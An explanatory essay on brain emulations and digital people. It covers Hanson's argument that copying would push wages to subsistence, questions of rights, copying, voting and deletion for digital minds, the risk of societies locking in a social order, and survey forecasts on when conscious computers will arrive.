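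Hanson assumes that emulation works and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then applies standard economics and other sciences to topics from cooling pipes to marriage. Karnofsky finds the result too specific and doubts that a real world of digital people would have much in common with it. That seems fair, because a scenario that depends on ten separate guesses, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of being entirely right. But the argument about wages, which underlies most of the book, depends on only a few of those guesses.

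### How copying lowers wages

Suppose that the lawyer earns $50 an hour and an emulation of her costs $1 an hour to run. Both figures are only illustrations. Competition then works like this:

1. The first company to run her emulation charges clients $40 an hour, which undercuts her, and keeps $39.
2. Other companies run copies of her, or of somebody equally good, and charge $20, then $10.
3. At $2 an hour, each extra copy still brings in $1 more than it costs, so somebody starts another one.
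4. The price stops falling near $1, because below that a copy can't pay for its own hardware.

Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage would also have to cover each copy's share of the training, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training one lawyer cost $500,000 and the company made 1,000 copies that each worked 10,000 hours, training would add only five cents:

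$1 + $500,000 ÷ (1,000 copies × 10,000 hours) = $1.05 an hour

The original lawyer can't compete with this, because $1.05 an hour won't pay for her food, let alone her rent.

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), finds much of Hanson's book unrigorous but accepts its Malthusian argument. In another Econlib post, he calls Malthus's model a "colossal failure" for biological humans but says it would work for minds that can be copied like software. Humans escaped Malthus's prediction partly because richer families chose to have fewer children. Raising a worker also takes about 20 years, whereas a copied lawyer could start work the same day.

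Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware and supporting utilities once there are ems of 1,000 different people to choose from and 1,000 useful ways of adjusting them. In a 2016 review titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asks whether wages would settle 50% above subsistence or only 1% above it. If subsistence cost $1 an hour, an em that worked twelve hours at $1.50 an hour could pay for six more hours of running time for sleep and leisure. At $1.01 an hour, it could pay for about seven more minutes.

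Ems could avoid this cost by making "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it finishes. Hanson thinks spurs would do most of the work, at a half or a third of the usual cost, presumably because nobody has to pay to run them outside working hours. Poor ems would mainly be short of running time. Hanson points out that they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and could spend what leisure they had in beautiful virtual surroundings.

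### Who gains

The main winners would be people who owned things before wages fell. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, another review of the book, says that Hanson expects the em economy to double at least once a month. If an investment kept pace with monthly doubling, after a year $1,000 would become:

$1,000 × 2¹² = about $4.1 million

Someone whose only asset was her job would have no wealth that could double. In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, Dourado accepts Hanson's basic economics and concludes that anyone without capital would live at subsistence. In a conversation that Econlib describes, Caplan and Hanson agreed that biological humans would stay well above subsistence, while the far more numerous machines would earn only enough to keep running. That may be true on average even if many humans have no income, so Hanson advises people to move their wealth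 away from wages.

Governments could change this result in several ways:

| Policy | Effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage for ems | Raises the pay of ems who have jobs | Work may move to places without one |
| Limits on copying | Keeps skilled workers scarce, so wages stay up | Needs enforcement almost everywhere |
| Basic income | Supports people whose wages are too low | Every new copy shares the same fund |
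| Shares in hardware for everyone | Gives people without savings part of the growth | Existing owners have to give something up |

Limits on copying would do most to protect wages. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could work, but says it would take a level of surveillance that is hard to manage. A basic income would probably need such limits too. If a country of 10 million people set aside $200 billion a year, each person would get $20,000. If companies then created a billion digital people with equal rights, the payment would fall to $198, enough to run one of them for little more than a week. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that governments could require anyone who creates a new mind to put up enough money for its needs, or could issue a fixed number of permits.

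### If AI comes first

Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, leaving a long period in which employers wanted ems. Superhuman AI now looks much more likely to come first. If an AI did an hour of the lawyer's work for ten cents, her emulation would be too expensive at $1, just as the lawyer herself was at $50. The 2026 memo estimated that an early emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, which would have to halve about 15 times to reach $1.

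The wage argument still holds after this change, since it applies to any worker that companies can copy cheaply. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI that can do human work. When more workers share the same machines and land, each tends to add less, which pushes wages down. New technology could keep wages stable or even raise them for a while by making labour more productive. But technological progress will probably slow eventually, and investment can't create more land, so Epoch AI thinks it highly plausible that human wages will fall below subsistence in the long run.

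If AI is cheaper than ems, most of what Hanson says about the ems themselves would be wrong. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person, and expects these people to be elite workaholics. But employers would have no reason to make a billion copies of a workaholic if AI could do the work for less. People would become digital because they wanted to live longer, or because somebody wanted their company. They would live as Hanson expects biological humans to live, on savings, state support or other people's goodwill.

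Karnofsky's picture holds up better. In the *Digital People FAQ*, a companion piece on Cold Takes, he says that neuroscientists are nowhere near understanding the brain well enough for uploading, and that digital people might arrive in the next few decades mainly because AI would speed up the research. His questions about who controls the computers and what rights digital people have don't depend on anyone needing their work. If anything, the questions are more urgent when nobody needs it, because digital people then can't bargain by threatening to stop working.

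### Why such a world might be good

Karnofsky considers escaping death a small benefit compared with the others. Digital people would need computers and energy, but they could be free of hunger, disease and severe pain. A virtual world could also make violence impossible, because its software could block the signals a person would receive when someone punched them.

Digital people could also learn more about how to live. Suppose the lawyer wonders whether she would be happier as a teacher. An emulation of her could make a copy that taught for five years, at high speed, and then reported back. The report would be better evidence than the accounts of other lawyers who had become teachers, because the copy started out exactly like her. But if the copy hated teaching, a person with five years of her own memories would have been unhappy for somebody else's benefit. Karnofsky thinks such experiments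 could teach people a great deal if scientists protected informed consent, and could lead to enormous abuse if they didn't.

A third benefit is that many more people could live. Digital people could exist wherever computers run, including around other stars, where there is far more energy and raw material than on Earth. This is a benefit only if it is good to create happy people, and not just to make existing people happy. Shulman and Bostrom object to the narrower view because, if morality concerned only people who already exist, nobody would have a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Some philosophers hold a middle view, that there is a strong reason not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. On that view, a vast digital population would be a large risk with no corresponding gain.

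### Mind children and selection

Moravec, who described the layer-by-layer brain operation, called intelligent machines our "mind children". He expected them to inherit human culture instead of human genes, and compared humanity to ageing parents who eventually give way to their offspring. An upload seems to fit this description best, because it would start with a real person's memories and affections. Hanson also calls ems our descendants, and asks readers to see the world from the ems' point of view before disowning them.

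Uploads might begin with human values and still, as a population, lose most of them. Suppose there are 1,000 uploads, each of a different person. All but one copy themselves cautiously, so their numbers grow by 10% a month. The other loves work, doesn't mind being copied, and doubles every month. After two years:

1 × 2²⁴ = 16.8 million copies of the keen worker

999 × 1.1²⁴ = about 9,800 copies of everyone else

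Over 99.9% of the population would then descend from one person. The population would reflect roughly that person's idea of a good life, even though nobody's values had changed and every mind was still recognisably human. Hanson expects ems to care more about work, hierarchy and religion than people in rich countries do now, and less about leisure and variety. He also thinks engineers are more likely to reduce ems' interest in things like art, sex and parenting than to remove any major human ability.

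He replies that productive people tend to be happier, and that most ems would think it good to be an em. A person who enjoys working 12 hours a day may indeed have a good life, but employers would select people for their willingness to work and be copied, which isn't the same as happiness. Anyone who complained would have few copies, so a survey of ems would find general approval even if the work was harming them. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, worry about this case, in which one unusually compliant person copies itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They think people should try not to create minds that will probably be deeply unhappy, even if those minds would say they were glad to exist.

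If AI did the work, employers would have no reason to select ems. But the people who most wanted copies of themselves and could pay for them would still become more common. Uploads would be likely to carry forward a wide range of human values only if somebody limited copying.

### Faulty early versions

Before any of this, engineers would have to get emulation to work, and the early emulations might suffer. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy, which is to treat virtual animals like the animals they imitate. The principle is cautious, because nobody knows whether an emulated mouse feels anything. Caution matters more with humans. Sandberg warned in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations "we have a duty to take care of". Researchers might be obliged to keep them running, and he was unsure whether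 they could store one and try to make a better version.

Storing a damaged emulation seems easier to defend than deleting it. An emulation that isn't running presumably feels nothing, so pausing it would be like keeping a badly injured patient under anaesthetic until doctors know how to help. The emulation would depend on later engineers to keep the file and to find a repair that preserved the same person. But researchers can't find out that an emulation is in pain until they have run it, and it may not be able to tell them. The person who was scanned might have agreed to this risk, but the emulation would suffer the harm.

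### Ownership and deletion

Sandberg told Gizmodo that digital minds could face illegal copying, editing and instant erasure, and that people could dispute who owns a brain scan. He also asked whether an emulation has a right to run at the same speed as the people around it.

In his Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky imagines a law that would deal with much of this. Digital people would have full legal rights. The owner of their server couldn't significantly change their surroundings without their consent, and would have to stop running anyone who asked. Everyone would start with a prepaid contract that ran until at least 100 years after their biological original was born. Copies would have rights of their own and owe nothing to whoever made them.

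If new copies needed the same contract, it would affect much more than security. For a copy of the lawyer at 40, at $1 an hour, it would cost:

60 years × 8,760 hours × $1 = $525,600

No company would pay that for a copy it needed for one afternoon, so the rule would end most of Hanson's trade in spurs. But after the afternoon's work, the company could slow the copy to a thousandth of human speed, cutting the bill to about $526. The law would therefore have to guarantee a speed as well as a length of time, which is why Sandberg's question matters. Once the contract runs out, a digital person's life depends on being able to pay.

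Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as losing some memories, not as dying. This is plausible for a copy that exists for an hour while the original carries on, since people who forget an hour don't think they have died. It becomes less plausible as the copy develops its own life. A spur that worked alone for a subjective year might have made friends and discoveries, and might no longer accept the plan it agreed to at the start.

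Hanson's main alternative to ending an em is to retire it at a slow speed, which is cheap because the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. An em that costs $1 an hour at human speed would cost about $9 a year at a thousandth of that speed. But Hanson also guesses that the em era will last only a year or two, so an em retired at that speed would experience less than 18 hours before the era ended.

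Even if the law banned slavery, someone might steal a copy of an em. Hanson argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, because a paid em earns little more than its hardware costs. Low wages wouldn't deter someone who wanted to torture a stolen copy or get secrets out of it, and Hanson accepts that most ems would fear this. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to check what happens on any computer capable of holding such a mind, including private ones. They suggest a digital inspector that searches a computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and forgets everything else.

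### Votes and claims on resources

If each copy had a vote, a candidate's richest supporter could swing an election by making a million copies of himself. Bostrom and Shulman say that governments would have to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of voters. In their 2020 paper, they suggest that someone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. That would be fair on the day of copying, but 20 years later each copy might have its own job, family and opinions, and still only a fraction of a vote. Hanson prefers to weight votes by speed, so an em that lived twice as fast would count twice. But running faster costs more, so his rule would let people buy influence directly.

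The same problem arises with money and other resources. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that can turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than a human can. They imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could support ten digital minds for a year:

10 minds × 12 months = 120 months of life, instead of one

Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure. Natural selection favored extreme pain from burns because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having offspring. No single meal matters as much, so there was less selection for equally strong pleasure. Engineers could design digital minds without this imbalance. If morality only required people to produce as much well-being as possible, humans would have to give up everything to super-beneficiaries, minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, once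 humans had nothing useful left to do.

Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this and instead propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. In an economy a million times as large as today's, the human share would still be 100 times today's whole economy, and the super-beneficiaries would lose almost nothing. The agreement would be hard to keep when humans are a tiny and much slower minority. Designers could build digital minds that want to protect human property, though Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is fair to engineer somebody's consent.

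*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper it responds to conflates two reasons why human claims might lose to those of digital minds. Individual digital minds might benefit more than humans do, or there might be far more of them. The difference matters for policy. A government could address the problem of numbers by limiting how many digital people anyone could create, which takes nothing from those who already exist. That limit wouldn't help with a single existing being that had a much stronger claim than any human.

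Digital people copied from humans would raise problems mainly because there could be so many of them. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. The lawyer's emulation would therefore matter as much as she does, if it was conscious. They add that equal status doesn't always require identical rules, and that human societies would surely limit reproduction too if humans could produce a baby every few minutes.

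### Making a social order permanent

Dictators today grow old, and they depend on soldiers and officials who may turn against them. Karnofsky describes how the ruler of a digital community could avoid both problems. After taking control of the server, the ruler rewrites the software so that certain things can't change, such as who is in power or which religion is dominant. If a change is about to happen anyway, the software resets the whole community, including people's minds, to an earlier state, so the citizens don't remember that they nearly brought the change about.

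A ruler could do something similar without putting everyone on one server. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes an institution that gives an AI the goal of enforcing its constitution and the power to do so. The institution stores copies of the AI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy them all, and reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still interpret the constitution the same way. Human constitutions change partly because each generation of judges reads them differently, whereas this institution could keep consulting its original interpreter.

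Stability also has benefits. Bostrom and Shulman note that if wars and revolutions sped up along with digital society, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. An upheaval that came every 50 years would come every 18 days in a society running a thousand times as fast. The same methods could protect minorities or prevent a dictator from ever taking power. Bostrom and Shulman want people to avoid making many permanent choices early, especially ones that would remove the wish to reverse them.

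The methods would still have weaknesses. Someone outside could destroy or hack the server, unless it was light years away, and a rival society might grow faster and take over. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls his treatment of permanence "pretty hand-wavy" and says he was criticised for it on Hanson's blog. But a social order could be a disaster for the people in it even if it didn't last for billions of years, and they might have no way to end it.

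Governments might need to monitor almost every computer to stop people from torturing copies of digital people or creating millions of copies to vote, but a government with that much surveillance power would be well placed to stay in power permanently. Splitting control of the hardware among several independent bodies would lower that risk, but it would also make abuse easier to hide.

### Forecasts of conscious computers

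Between February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and seven professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds that could benefit or suffer at least roughly as much as a typical human. The median answers were:

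| Claim | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Somebody will create one eventually | 73% |
| By 2025 | 4.5% |
| By 2030 | 20% |
| By 2040 | 40% |
| By 2050 | 50% |
| By 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, but only 15% among the professional forecasters. Seven forecasters are too few to support a firm conclusion, though their profession gives them less reason to favour a high number.

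*The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. Their median estimates gave AI a 25 to 30% chance of having subjective experience by 2034. People who study consciousness may be more doubtful. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked 247 people, recruited through two consciousness conferences, which groups have some conscious members. 6% selected current AI systems and 39% selected future ones. The question had no option for people who were unsure, so some of those who didn't select AI may not have known.

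These figures are not forecasts for uploads. Caviola and Saad's participants thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be an AI made by machine learning. The neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey gave a median date of about 2125 for human emulation.

Caviola and Saad also asked how quickly digital minds would grow in number if the first was such an AI and arrived by 2040. The median answer was that digital minds would together be able to benefit or suffer as much as a billion humans within five years. Most of the legal questions about copying, voting and ownership would come up in that time, which is about one parliamentary term. Participants disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good overall, but leaned slightly towards yes. They also slightly favoured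 a ban on creating digital minds until 2040. Supporters wanted more time to prepare, while opponents feared that the first digital minds would then arrive when more was at stake.
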